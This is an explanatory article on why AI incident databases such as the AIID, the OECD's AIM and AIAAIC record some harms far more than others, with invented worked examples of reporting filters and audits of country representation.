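# Selective observability and bias in AI incident databases

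## What AI incident databases record and how they collect it

An AI incident database is a collection of records, usually public, about events in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm. One entry may describe a driverless car that struck a pedestrian, and another a fraudster who used a cloned voice to gain access to someone's savings. Engineers and product managers search these databases for what has already gone wrong with systems like their own. Researchers, journalists and legislators also count the entries and treat the counts as evidence of how common a harm is or how fast it is growing. This use is much harder to defend than searching, because most entries begin with a news article, so harms that journalists don't cover usually go unrecorded.

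McGregor (2020) set out the AI Incident Database (AIID) in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelling it on the shared databases where aviation investigators file their findings on accidents and near-accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. He partly credited this practice for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aviation records rest on flight data and expert investigation, whereas the AIID indexes documents that other people have published, mostly press articles. McGregor took its numbering from cybersecurity, where a shared catalogue gives every publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier that anyone can cite. Each AI incident likewise has one number, under which the editors gather all the reports about it. Incident 3, for instance, joined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing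 737 MAX 8.

### Incidents, near harms and hazards

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Each qualifier broadens the definition. "Alleged" means that the editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. A system can be "implicated" without being the main cause; the editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. "Near harm" covers events in which something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not events in which the robot detects its own fault and stops. The editors classify flaws and concerns that don't involve a specific event separately, as "issues".

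The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws its line at actual harm. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
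- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. The case of the robot that a worker switched off in time is therefore an incident for the AIID and a hazard for the OECD. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected to bring the AIID's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the AIID guide of October 2026 still uses "issues".

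The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) records events that could plausibly lead to harm as well as those that have caused it, and "plausibly" covers a wide range. On 10 November 2026 its entries included a German official's forecast that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Neither had harmed anyone yet, but each adds one to the headline total of "incidents & hazards", so anyone who cites that total as a number of harms is also counting predictions.

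### How the AIID collects: submissions and editors

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on submissions. Anyone can submit a link, and the database's *About* page invites readers to do so even when they doubt that an event qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Some also set keyword alerts, run searches, or use translation software to reach sources in other languages.

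The work is shared even less widely than the figure of 123 suggests. The leaderboard on the AI Incident Database's site lists 3,336 reports under Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, which is well over half of all submissions. Atherton and McGregor are the only two people the site names as incident editors. The contents of the database therefore depend heavily on what a handful of people read, which languages they read in, and how much time they have. When one editor has less time, the database can show fewer incidents even if AI harm has not declined.

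An editor first stores a submitted source as a report, with its title, author, date and complete text, and searches the existing entries for the event it describes. If the event is already there, the editor adds the report to the others under the same number. A later lawsuit, recall or regulator's finding does not start a new incident. For a new event to be added, the source must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and actual harm or a credible near harm, and the evidence must support all four. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the organisation or person that used the system, the harmed parties and the system itself.

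The rules that exclude speculation also exclude some real harm. If a study finds that a scoring system refuses one group more often than another, Atherton and McGregor would have the editors file it as an issue rather than an incident until someone can identify particular events behind the statistic. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people is therefore hard to record as an incident if none of them has told their story.

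The AI Incident Database also adds incidents long after they happened or were first reported. In September 2026, its front page showed a new entry on a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, based on a television report from October 2022. Another new entry concerned a knife attack on three small children in Zürich in October 2024. A Swiss newspaper had reported the attacker's use of ChatGPT, citing the indictment, nearly two years after the attack.

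### How AIM collects: automated news monitoring

AIM uses software instead of submitters and editors. It gets its articles from Event Registry, a news intelligence platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". AIM retrieves only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, and analyses about 1,000 of them a day.

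A small language model reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model then checks the remaining events and sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software repeats the process on the individual articles and gives the event the most common label. For example, if an event was first labeled an incident but two of its three articles are labeled hazards, the event is relabeled a hazard.

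Next, AIM ranks the articles by the standing of each outlet in its own country and selects the top three, all from different outlets. A language model uses those three to write the entry's title and summary and to fill in the country, the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. The ranking therefore affects what an entry contains, but whether the entry exists depends on the earlier steps, above all on whether Event Registry picked up the story and tagged it as being about AI. The software would miss a local newspaper story about a wrongly stopped benefit payment if the story never mentioned an algorithm.

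The last step is grouping, in which AIM finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new summary and has a language model decide whether the event belongs with any of them or needs its own entry. The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and it adds further articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that an article appearing later is likely to become a separate event.

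AIM's four-day window for grouping coverage suits a car crash better than a wrongful arrest, where the victim may learn of the face-recognition match months afterwards and the court case comes later still. Coverage of a single incident often continues for months or years, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so AIM can split one incident across several entries. It also includes composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern or trend, stored as if each were a single event.

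The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report, and it now labels AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". An AIM entry is good evidence that news outlets described an AI harm or danger in a given week, but weaker evidence about the harm itself.

### AIAAIC, and how large the databases are

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a smaller, independent public-interest project, curated by hand like the AIID but with a wider scope. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the repository's curators accept controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Using all three databases together broadens coverage less than one might hope because, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), they all rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

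In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM's combined total grew from about 14,557 in late April, according to the OECD, to about 18,935 by 10 November 2026, an average of 22 entries a day. The OECD's documentation gives the rate as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. The database may contain fewer incidents than that, because its editors can retire a number when two entries turn out to describe the same event.

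In the spring figures, AIM had six times as many incidents as the AIID, but that does not mean it had found six times as much harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases as they stood in early September 2026. It used language models to remove AIM entries that reported no actual harm or gave AI no part in causing it, and to combine records of the same event. That left 9,001 distinct incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 were in the AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in AIM. Some duplicates probably remain, because the models were instructed to keep records separate when in doubt. Still, about two-thirds of the incidents were only in AIM, which is too many for leftover duplicates to be a likely explanation. The hand-curated databases evidently miss many harms that were reported in the news, and these figures don't measure how many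 harms went unreported.

### Selective observability

A raw count, Mengesha and colleagues argue, mixes up at least three things. One is exposure, the number of occasions on which a harm could occur, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven. Another is how often harm happens per occasion. The third is how likely people are to notice and report a harm once it has happened; extended to cover the whole route into a particular database, this becomes the inclusion probability, the chance that a harm ends up as an entry there. Multiplied together, they give the number of entries one should expect:

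**expected count = exposure × harm per exposure × inclusion probability**

Suppose three countries each run a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits, and a harm means someone loses money by following wrong advice. The numbers below are invented.

| Country | Conversations | Harm per conversation | Harms that occurred | Inclusion probability | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
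| B | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| C | 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

A database would show 20 entries for each country, and its readers would see only this last column. But country B has ten times as many victims as country A because more people use an equally reliable chatbot, and country C's chatbot is twenty times as dangerous.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If country A has 40 entries the following year, use or the error rate may have doubled, or a national newspaper may have assigned a reporter to the story, raising the inclusion probability to 40%. The count can even rise while the harm falls. If the error rate halves, so that 50 people lose money instead of 100, but the inclusion probability rises to 80%, the database will show 40 entries, twice as many as before.

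AI incident databases are subject to selective observability, which means that the chance of a harm being seen and recorded depends on what kind of harm it is, whom it affects and where it happens. This can distort how common different harms appear relative to each other. Suppose a fatal car crash has a 50% chance of being recorded and a wrongly refused benefit has a 1% chance. Then 40 crashes and 2,000 refusals would each produce about 20 entries, and the two harms would look equally common, although refusals were 50 times as frequent. If every harm had the same 10% chance of being recorded, the totals would be too low by a factor of ten, but the proportions would be about right and the database would still be a representative sample.

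For a database that covers many kinds of harm, the expected total is a sum over the kinds, each with its own exposure, harm rate and inclusion probability. More submissions of the same sort do not correct the proportions. If contributors read twice as much of the same newspapers, both inclusion probabilities in the example may rise, but crashes will still be much more likely to be included.

The formula is a simplification. It gives an average, and real counts vary around it. It also assumes that each harm produces at most one entry, which duplicates and composite narratives can make false. But it still shows that a count alone does not measure danger. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. The same problem exists in aviation. According to *The Agent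 Incident Registry*, NASA states that the reports in its voluntary aviation safety system cannot be used to determine a total frequency or a stable trend.

### Open-source investigation

People who document wars and police violence have worked with selective records for much longer than people who document AI incidents. Open-source investigation means establishing facts from publicly available material, such as videos, satellite images, social media posts and official records, using documented methods to collect, preserve and verify it. For example, an investigator who finds a video of an air strike saves a copy before the platform removes it and notes where and when they got it. The investigator then compares buildings in the video with satellite images to identify the location, and looks for another person's recording of the strike. Because each step is documented, a colleague or a court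 can check it.

AI incident databases can learn mostly how to handle partial evidence from the investigation of armed conflict. The party that knows most about an air strike rarely releases its records, so investigators separate what the available evidence shows from what they infer. Groups that count the dead similarly separate the deaths they have documented from their estimate of those that nobody recorded. They also don't assume that a district with no reports is peaceful, because the fighting that killed people may also have cut the telephone lines.

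The AIID's rules already include some of these habits. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the full text of a source without rewriting it, to avoid screenshots whose origin can't be traced, and to search local outlets and non-English terms when they can. They also caution that a lack of records does not show that a country or sector has had no incidents. Not all of the methods will transfer to AI incidents. Anyone nearby can photograph the crater from an air strike, but a person wrongly refused a loan receives only a letter, and the proof that a model made the decision may exist only in the lender's logs.

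## How a harm fails to reach a database

The inclusion probability is easier to understand and improve when broken into steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters between a harm and a public entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and then recognise that an AI system was involved. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A harm stopped by any filter leaves no entry, and a reader of the database can't tell which filter stopped it.

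### The six filters

An AI's mistake is hardest to detect when it looks as if nothing happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AIID. One involved a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had a significantly higher error rate than advertised. A patient whose sepsis the algorithm missed would have no way of knowing that it should have raised an alarm. The problem appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes for many patients. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes a harm that can be just as hard to see, in which credit scoring systems exclude informal workers from finance. A street trader who never gets a loan offer may not know that a system produced a score.

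At the attribution filter, people know about the harm but blame something other than the AI system. Orembo cites an international scientific panel's finding that translation systems have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". If a patient followed such a translation and fell ill, the clinic would probably record a poisoning, and perhaps nobody would ask what had translated the instructions.

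A harm can be attributed to AI without anyone identifying who developed or deployed the system. In 9.4% of the AIID incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. A deepfake is itself evidence that somebody used AI, whereas a loan refusal looks the same whether or not AI was used to make the decision.

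The recording filter nearly kept a case in Westfield, New Jersey, out of the databases. In October 2023 a high school there learned that AI-generated nude images of its female students had circulated over the summer. Some students and staff had reportedly seen them in private group chats, but the police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace their origin or identify who had made them. The case still became Incident 597 in the AIID, probably because parents organised meetings and pressed the school for a stronger response, and the press covered the dispute. If the families had kept quiet, the case could easily have gone unrecorded for lack of images.

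Records of automated decisions can disappear too. In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, and the lender eventually replaces it before anyone identifies the pattern. Unless the lender kept the old model and its decisions, a researcher who became suspicious later would have little to examine.

Disclosure fails when good records exist but stay private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents if the reports are internal to the developer. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. According to Mengesha and colleagues, there was no equivalent figure for Google's Gemini by May 2026. That doesn't mean Gemini's users were at less risk.

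Companies often stay silent for legal reasons, and individuals have their own reasons to do so. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suspect that people who use AI at work or in their studies without permission often hide it, so this use rarely appears in incident reports however common it is. Children mostly depend on adults to speak for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

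A reporter who has the evidence must still think it is news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Coverage may also depend on timing. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. They attribute this to the other news crowding the disaster out of the media. An AI harm that comes to light in the week of an election could lose coverage in the same way.

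Capture is the step from a published article to the database. Richards and colleagues write that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media are submitted to the AIID, and that almost all of those submissions come from English-language reports. The interests of individual editors also affect which incidents are captured. Seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, an AI product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that this focus could come from the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

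Finally, a captured report can fall outside the database's scope. Li and colleagues note that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". If people gradually lose the habit of thinking critically because they rely on chatbots, there is no single event to record.

Definitions also affect whose harm counts. *Understanding AI and power* argues that the recognition of harm follows existing hierarchies of visibility, and describes the low-paid data workers and content moderators whose labour AI depends on. The OECD's definition could cover harms to these workers, because it includes labour rights violations that result from developing an AI system. The AIID would include such harms only if a specific event implicated a system.

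### A worked example

The pass rates below are invented. They compare a shocking reply from an American chatbot with a discriminatory credit score in a country where English is not the main language.

| Filter | Shocking chatbot reply | Discriminatory credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capture | 0.7 | 0.3 |
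| Scope | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| **All six multiplied** | **about 39%** | **about 0.16%** |

None of the rates for the credit score is close to zero, but together they exclude nearly every case. Suppose there are 1,000 shocking chatbot replies and 10,000 discriminatory credit scores. The database would contain about 388 entries for the chatbot and 16 for the lender, so the chatbot harm would appear about 24 times as often even though the credit harm is ten times as common.

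Even the 0.9 for scope is generous, because it applies only if the report describes a particular applicant. If most reports gave only a statistical disparity, which the AIID's editors file as an issue, the rate might be 0.1, and about two of the 10,000 scores would be recorded as incidents.

Suppose the database hires enough multilingual editors to capture every published report about the lender. The capture rate rises from 0.3 to 1 and the number of entries from 16 to 54, but the chatbot still has seven times as many. Only 60 of the 10,000 credit harms reached publication, so the new editors could not find the other 9,940. Perfect attribution alone would produce 81 entries. Raising detection, attribution and disclosure to 0.9 together would produce about 984.

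Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these filters "compound multiplicatively". Multiplying the rates is exact, with no assumption of independence, if each rate counts only the harms that passed every earlier filter. The 0.2 for attribution, for example, would then mean 20% of the credit harms already detected. If each rate is instead measured separately across all harms, multiplying them assumes that passing one filter doesn't change the chance of passing the next.

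Multiplying the average pass rates of filters such as disclosure and capture assumes that the filters are independent, which is often false. Suppose half of all victims have a lawyer or an organised group behind them, and 90% of their cases pass each filter. The other half have no support, and 10% of their cases pass each filter. The average rate at each filter is 50%, so multiplication predicts that 25% of cases get through. In fact 41% do, and about 99% of those come from victims with support. The correlation lets in more cases than expected and makes the record less representative. The correlation can also be negative. If a company's private monitoring is the best way to detect a certain failure, the cases it detects may be the least likely to become public, and multiplying the average rates would then overestimate how many get through.

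The filters can also affect one another. If a lender deletes the log showing that a model made a decision, for example, attribution fails too. A rule that lenders must tell applicants when a model has scored them could improve both detection and attribution, and give applicants a document to show a journalist. But limited staff can cancel out a gain elsewhere. One prolific AIID submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. If ten times as many harms became public, the same people would probably record a smaller share of them.

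### Why consumer-facing failures pass easily

When a chatbot insults someone, the user sees the insult, knows which product produced it, and can post a screenshot within a minute. One person can therefore detect, attribute, record and disclose the harm without help from the company, a court or an expert. The screenshot and a familiar brand name make the story easy for a journalist to publish and for a database to pick up. Within 24 hours of its release, for instance, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter, where anyone could read and copy them.

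The AIID's contents fit this account. Richards and colleagues found that users were among those harmed in 76% of the incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. These incidents mostly concerned social media, along with 41 crashes of Tesla cars. The figure doesn't prove that visibility is the reason, since products with many users will also harm more of them.

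Someone whose job application a model has rejected is much less able to report the harm, because they see the decision but not the model's output, and they usually can't name the product. The developer was unidentifiable in 32% of AIID incidents that harmed people who encountered an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping. Cases in which the victims never suspected that AI was involved are presumably missing from the database altogether.

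The advantage that consumer-facing failures have in reaching a database seems to come from output that people outside the company can see, whether or not the victim is a customer. Li and colleagues examined 499 generative-AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and most of them harmed people who had not used the system. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes. The victim of a deepfake, or a friend, can often see the fake and save a copy.

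Some institutions expose failures that would otherwise stay private. Of the incidents in Li and colleagues' data where invented AI answers harmed someone's rights or civil liberties, all but one involved false information presented in court. Chatbots invent facts in many other settings, but in court the other side has a reason to check the citations, and a judge's criticism often becomes a public document.

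Consumer products also do harm that users see but don't publish. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations in 2025. The estimate is rough, because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. The researchers found 12 matching entries in the AIID for the same year, but only six were individual cases; three were safety tests and three were composite narratives. The users could easily have taken screenshots, but few people want to publish a conversation about wanting to die. Such a conversation has little chance of becoming an entry unless it leads to physical harm.

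### Harms that build up slowly

A harm with no clear beginning is less likely to pass each filter. Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, uses "slow violence" to mean destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, often across a wide area. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and well into the 1980s women there were giving birth to babies so severely deformed that they lived only a few hours. Nixon argues that people usually expect newsworthy violence to be "event focused, time bound, and body bound", but these deaths came decades after the explosions.

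Disaster coverage offers some support for the idea that slow harms get less media attention. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that media attention across borders was heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Droughts are slow, but many floods are not, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

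Teo (2025) applies Nixon's idea of slow violence to AI in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*. She argues that people are increasingly unable to understand the harms AI systems cause them or to hold anyone accountable. Orembo uses the same term for an automated welfare system that gives claimants no way to appeal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems as harms to children that incident records probably undercount.

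Suppose a teenager spends a little more time each month with a companion chatbot and a little less with friends. After two years the harm may be serious, but an editor could not name the day the incident happened. The harm will probably enter a database only if a distinct event occurs, such as a lawsuit or a suicide. A single entry may then represent years of harm to many people, and its date will be a poor guide to when the harm began.

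In *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, Davies (2019) objects to the phrase "out of sight" by asking, "out of sight to whom?" Between 2016 and 2018 he did research in Freetown, a small Louisiana community on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. Residents noticed the effects of pollution in their daily lives and could describe them. Davies concludes that there are plenty of such stories, and that slow violence persists because the stories of people like these don't count.

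If he is right, people notice some slow AI harms, but those harms are lost at a later stage, before they reach a database. Welfare claimants know when their payments have stopped, and may have been telling neighbours and local charities about it for years. Database staff could learn a lot by asking those charities. The objection is less convincing for the informal workers in Orembo's credit example. People who live beside a refinery can smell it, but workers may have nothing to notice when a lender scores them without telling them.

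### Large events and small ones

People who count deaths in war have measured a related problem. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) defines event-size bias as a difference in the chance of being reported that depends on an event's size. A bomb in a market kills many people in public and attracts many reporters, but if someone murders one person at night and hides the body, the family may be too frightened to report it.

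Price and Ball cite Carpenter and colleagues, who compared two records of violence in Iraq, the American military's log of significant acts and Iraq Body Count, which is based on media reports and other sources. Of the events that killed at least 20 people, 94.1% were probably in both records, compared with 17.4% of the events that killed one person. These percentages measure the overlap between the lists, not the probability that either list included an event, but a gap that wide is strong evidence that at least one list was missing many small events.

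Price and Ball then counted the sources behind each event in Iraq Body Count. Nearly a third of the single-victim events had only one source, and almost none had three or more. Larger events tended to have more sources. If so many small events had only one source, many others probably had none and were never recorded.

Four organisations kept lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus, and all four lists peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show very little killing before or after it, but the fourth shows killings rising month by month for a year beforehand. A reader with only the first three would have taken the massacre for an isolated event in a fairly calm place. Adding more media sources wouldn't necessarily have corrected this, because, as Price and Ball warn, sources that are all more likely to report large events can make the bias worse.

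Part of this carries over to AI, because more victims usually means more people who might speak to a reporter. Suppose each victim independently has a 5% chance (another invented figure) of getting the story published. An event with one victim would be reported 5% of the time, and an event with 20 victims 64% of the time. This is a reasonable model of a driverless bus crash with 20 passengers on board.

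A scoring system that wrongly refuses 10,000 loans may harm far more people than a bus accident, yet attract less attention. The bus passengers all know what happened, whereas each loan applicant opens a letter alone. If none of the applicants can tell that a model was involved, their chances of reporting it are all close to zero for the same reason, so having more victims does little to make a report more likely. To a journalist, the refusals look like 10,000 small private disappointments. A large number of victims therefore doesn't make an AI harm visible unless they can discover that the same thing happened to all of them.

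An AI harm with only one victim can be very visible if it is strange enough or involves someone famous. Incident 901 in the AIID concerns a French interior decorator who reportedly sent $850,000 to scammers who used AI-generated images to impersonate the actor Brad Pitt. Conflict data has a similar exception, since journalists often report the killing of a single prominent person.

Repeating Price and Ball's test on the AIID would require care with report counts and composite narratives. In March 2025, each incident had between one and 58 reports, but Richards and colleagues decided against using that number to measure media attention because it often depends on how long one submitter kept searching. Composite narratives resemble a problem in Price and Ball's Iraq data, from which they removed events with more than 50 victims because many were totals that morgues and other institutions had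 released in batches. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, nearly all of them from two composite narratives. One of those narratives was based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and if left in the data, that company statistic would look like one of the largest AI incidents on record.

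## Measuring which harms are over- and under-represented

The six filters suggest which harms a database is likely to miss, but not how many. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour dramatic, novel harms to English-speaking victims who speak up, and to cover less well algorithmic bias that surfaces only in lawsuits or terrorist uses of AI that governments keep secret. Testing expectations like these requires information from outside the database, because the missing harms can't be counted from its entries.

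### How an audit works

An audit compares the make-up of a database with the make-up of something else:

1. Choose an attribute, such as the victim's country, and define it tightly enough that two people would label the same entry in the same way.
2. Find an outside benchmark for that attribute, such as each country's share of the world's population, of AI users or, best of all, of the harms.
3. Divide the share in the database by the share in the benchmark. A representation ratio of 1 means that the two match, and 0.5 means that a group has half the entries the benchmark would predict.
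4. Write down what the benchmark misses, and repeat the comparison with a different one.

Identifying who deployed an AI system can be difficult. In one incident, the AIID lists the hackers who exploited an AI system at Meta as its deployers, alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore ignored the databases' own labels and had two language models identify the deployers. They measured agreement between the models with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the type of risk but between 0.66 and 0.84 for the deployer, so a small difference between two companies' shares could easily come from labelling.

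A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a database neglects a group, because AI use is uneven too. If the benchmark measures exposure, the formula for expected counts gives, for any two groups A and B:

**ratio for A ÷ ratio for B = (harm per exposure in A ÷ harm per exposure in B) × (inclusion probability in A ÷ inclusion probability in B)**

Only the last factor, the inclusion probability, measures selection. Using population as the benchmark adds another unknown, the amount of exposure per person. A list of the harms themselves removes both exposure and harm rates from the comparison, so any remaining difference must come from the inclusion probability. Such lists are rare, so most audits have to benchmark against population or usage.

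### Africa against four benchmarks

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that incidents from African countries averaged about 1.3% of those in AIM and 4.2% of those in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Its share of incidents is therefore less than a quarter of its share of population in the AIID, and about a fourteenth in AIM.

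People who seldom encounter AI have fewer chances to be harmed by it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Africa's share of those users has to be estimated from Microsoft's rates for individual countries, which the news site iAfrica reports as about 15% in Namibia and Botswana, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, and below 8% in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda. Giving more weight to the most populous countries suggests an African average of around 10%. Because so many Africans are children, the continent has only about 16% of the world's working-age people. Its share of users is therefore about 9% (16% × 10 ÷ 17.8). It would be 7% if the average rate were 8%, and 11% if the rate were 12%.

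Internet access offers a rough check. EconoTimes' *Africa's Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (2026) reports that 28% of Africans, about 420 million people, used mobile internet on their own devices at the end of 2025. The marketing agency We Are Social estimates that close to 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline, which leaves about 6.1 billion online. Africa therefore has about 7% of the world's internet users, or somewhat more counting people who go online only through shared phones or computers.

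A lower estimate comes from Anthropic, which found that Nigerians used its chatbot Claude only a fifth as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict. If all of Africa resembled Nigeria, the continent would account for about 3% of Claude use.

| Benchmark | Africa's share | Ratio for AIM | Ratio for the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 18% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Generative-AI users | about 9% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
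| Internet users | about 7% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Claude use, at Nigeria's rate | about 3% | 0.4 | 1.3 |

AIM has too few African entries by every benchmark. The AIID has less than a quarter of the African entries expected from Africa's share of population, about half of those expected from its share of users, and slightly more than expected from the Claude figure. The Claude benchmark, in the last row, is the weakest because it applies one company's data on one country to the whole continent.

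The best benchmark depends on the harm. Iradukunda reports that most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and other information-related harms. Someone can lose their savings to a cloned voice without ever having used AI, but they usually need a phone, so the number of internet users is probably the best benchmark for scams. For wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches, the number of searches would be a better benchmark, and chatbot use would be almost irrelevant.

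Even a perfect measure of use would leave the harm rate unknown. If Africa has 9% of users, its ratio in the AIID is about 44% of the ratio for the rest of the world. If AI use were equally dangerous everywhere, a harm in Africa would be 44% as likely to be recorded as a harm elsewhere. But Iradukunda cites research showing that models behave less safely in languages with little training data, and Africa has many such languages. If African users suffered twice as much harm per person as users elsewhere, the figure would fall to 22%. If they suffered less than half as much, perhaps because they used AI less often or for less risky tasks, the AIID might have no bias against Africa.

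Comparing AIM with the AIID avoids this problem, because the same harms happened whichever database recorded them. Africa's share of the AIID is more than three times its share of AIM, and that difference must come from how the two collect and define incidents. Iradukunda notes that the AIID's editors scan African news sources and fact-checking services. AIM probably still has more African incidents, because it is much larger. Multiplying the shares by the databases' totals from spring 2026 would give about 120 African incidents in AIM and 60 in the AIID.

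Usage figures also disagree. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reported a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, whereas Microsoft's figure for the country is 8.7%. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* explains that the survey uses a much broader definition of AI use, while Microsoft counts only users of standalone tools such as ChatGPT, as a share of the whole working-age population. The world average is 81.2% in the survey and 17.8% in Microsoft's data, so Kenya is 20% above average by the first measure and at about half the average by the second.

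Microsoft's estimates are especially uncertain for Africa. The company scales up data from its own products using estimates of computer ownership and of the ratio of mobile to desktop use (*AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). Where data are too thin, it gives a country its region's average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

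The dates don't match either, because the incidents go back to 2020 and the usage figures only to 2025. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. Africa's share of use was therefore probably smaller in earlier years, so comparing incidents since 2020 with current use may overstate how under-represented Africa is in the incident data.

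### Countries, languages and companies

The United States, by contrast, is over-represented. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) tabulated the 905 incidents that AIAAIC listed as of May 2024. The United States accounted for 424 of them, or 46.9%, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5% and China with 5.9%. India, home to about one in six of the world's people, accounted for 2.3%.

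Americans are about 4% of the world's population and, based on Microsoft's usage rates, about 7% of its generative-AI users. The American share of AIAAIC is therefore between six and twelve times as large as these shares. Labelling may explain some of the excess, because AIAAIC's country field can mean where an incident originated as well as where it mainly had its effects. If an American company's chatbot harms someone in Brazil, the entry may count as American. Americans also encounter some systems, such as driverless taxis, that most of the world doesn't yet have.

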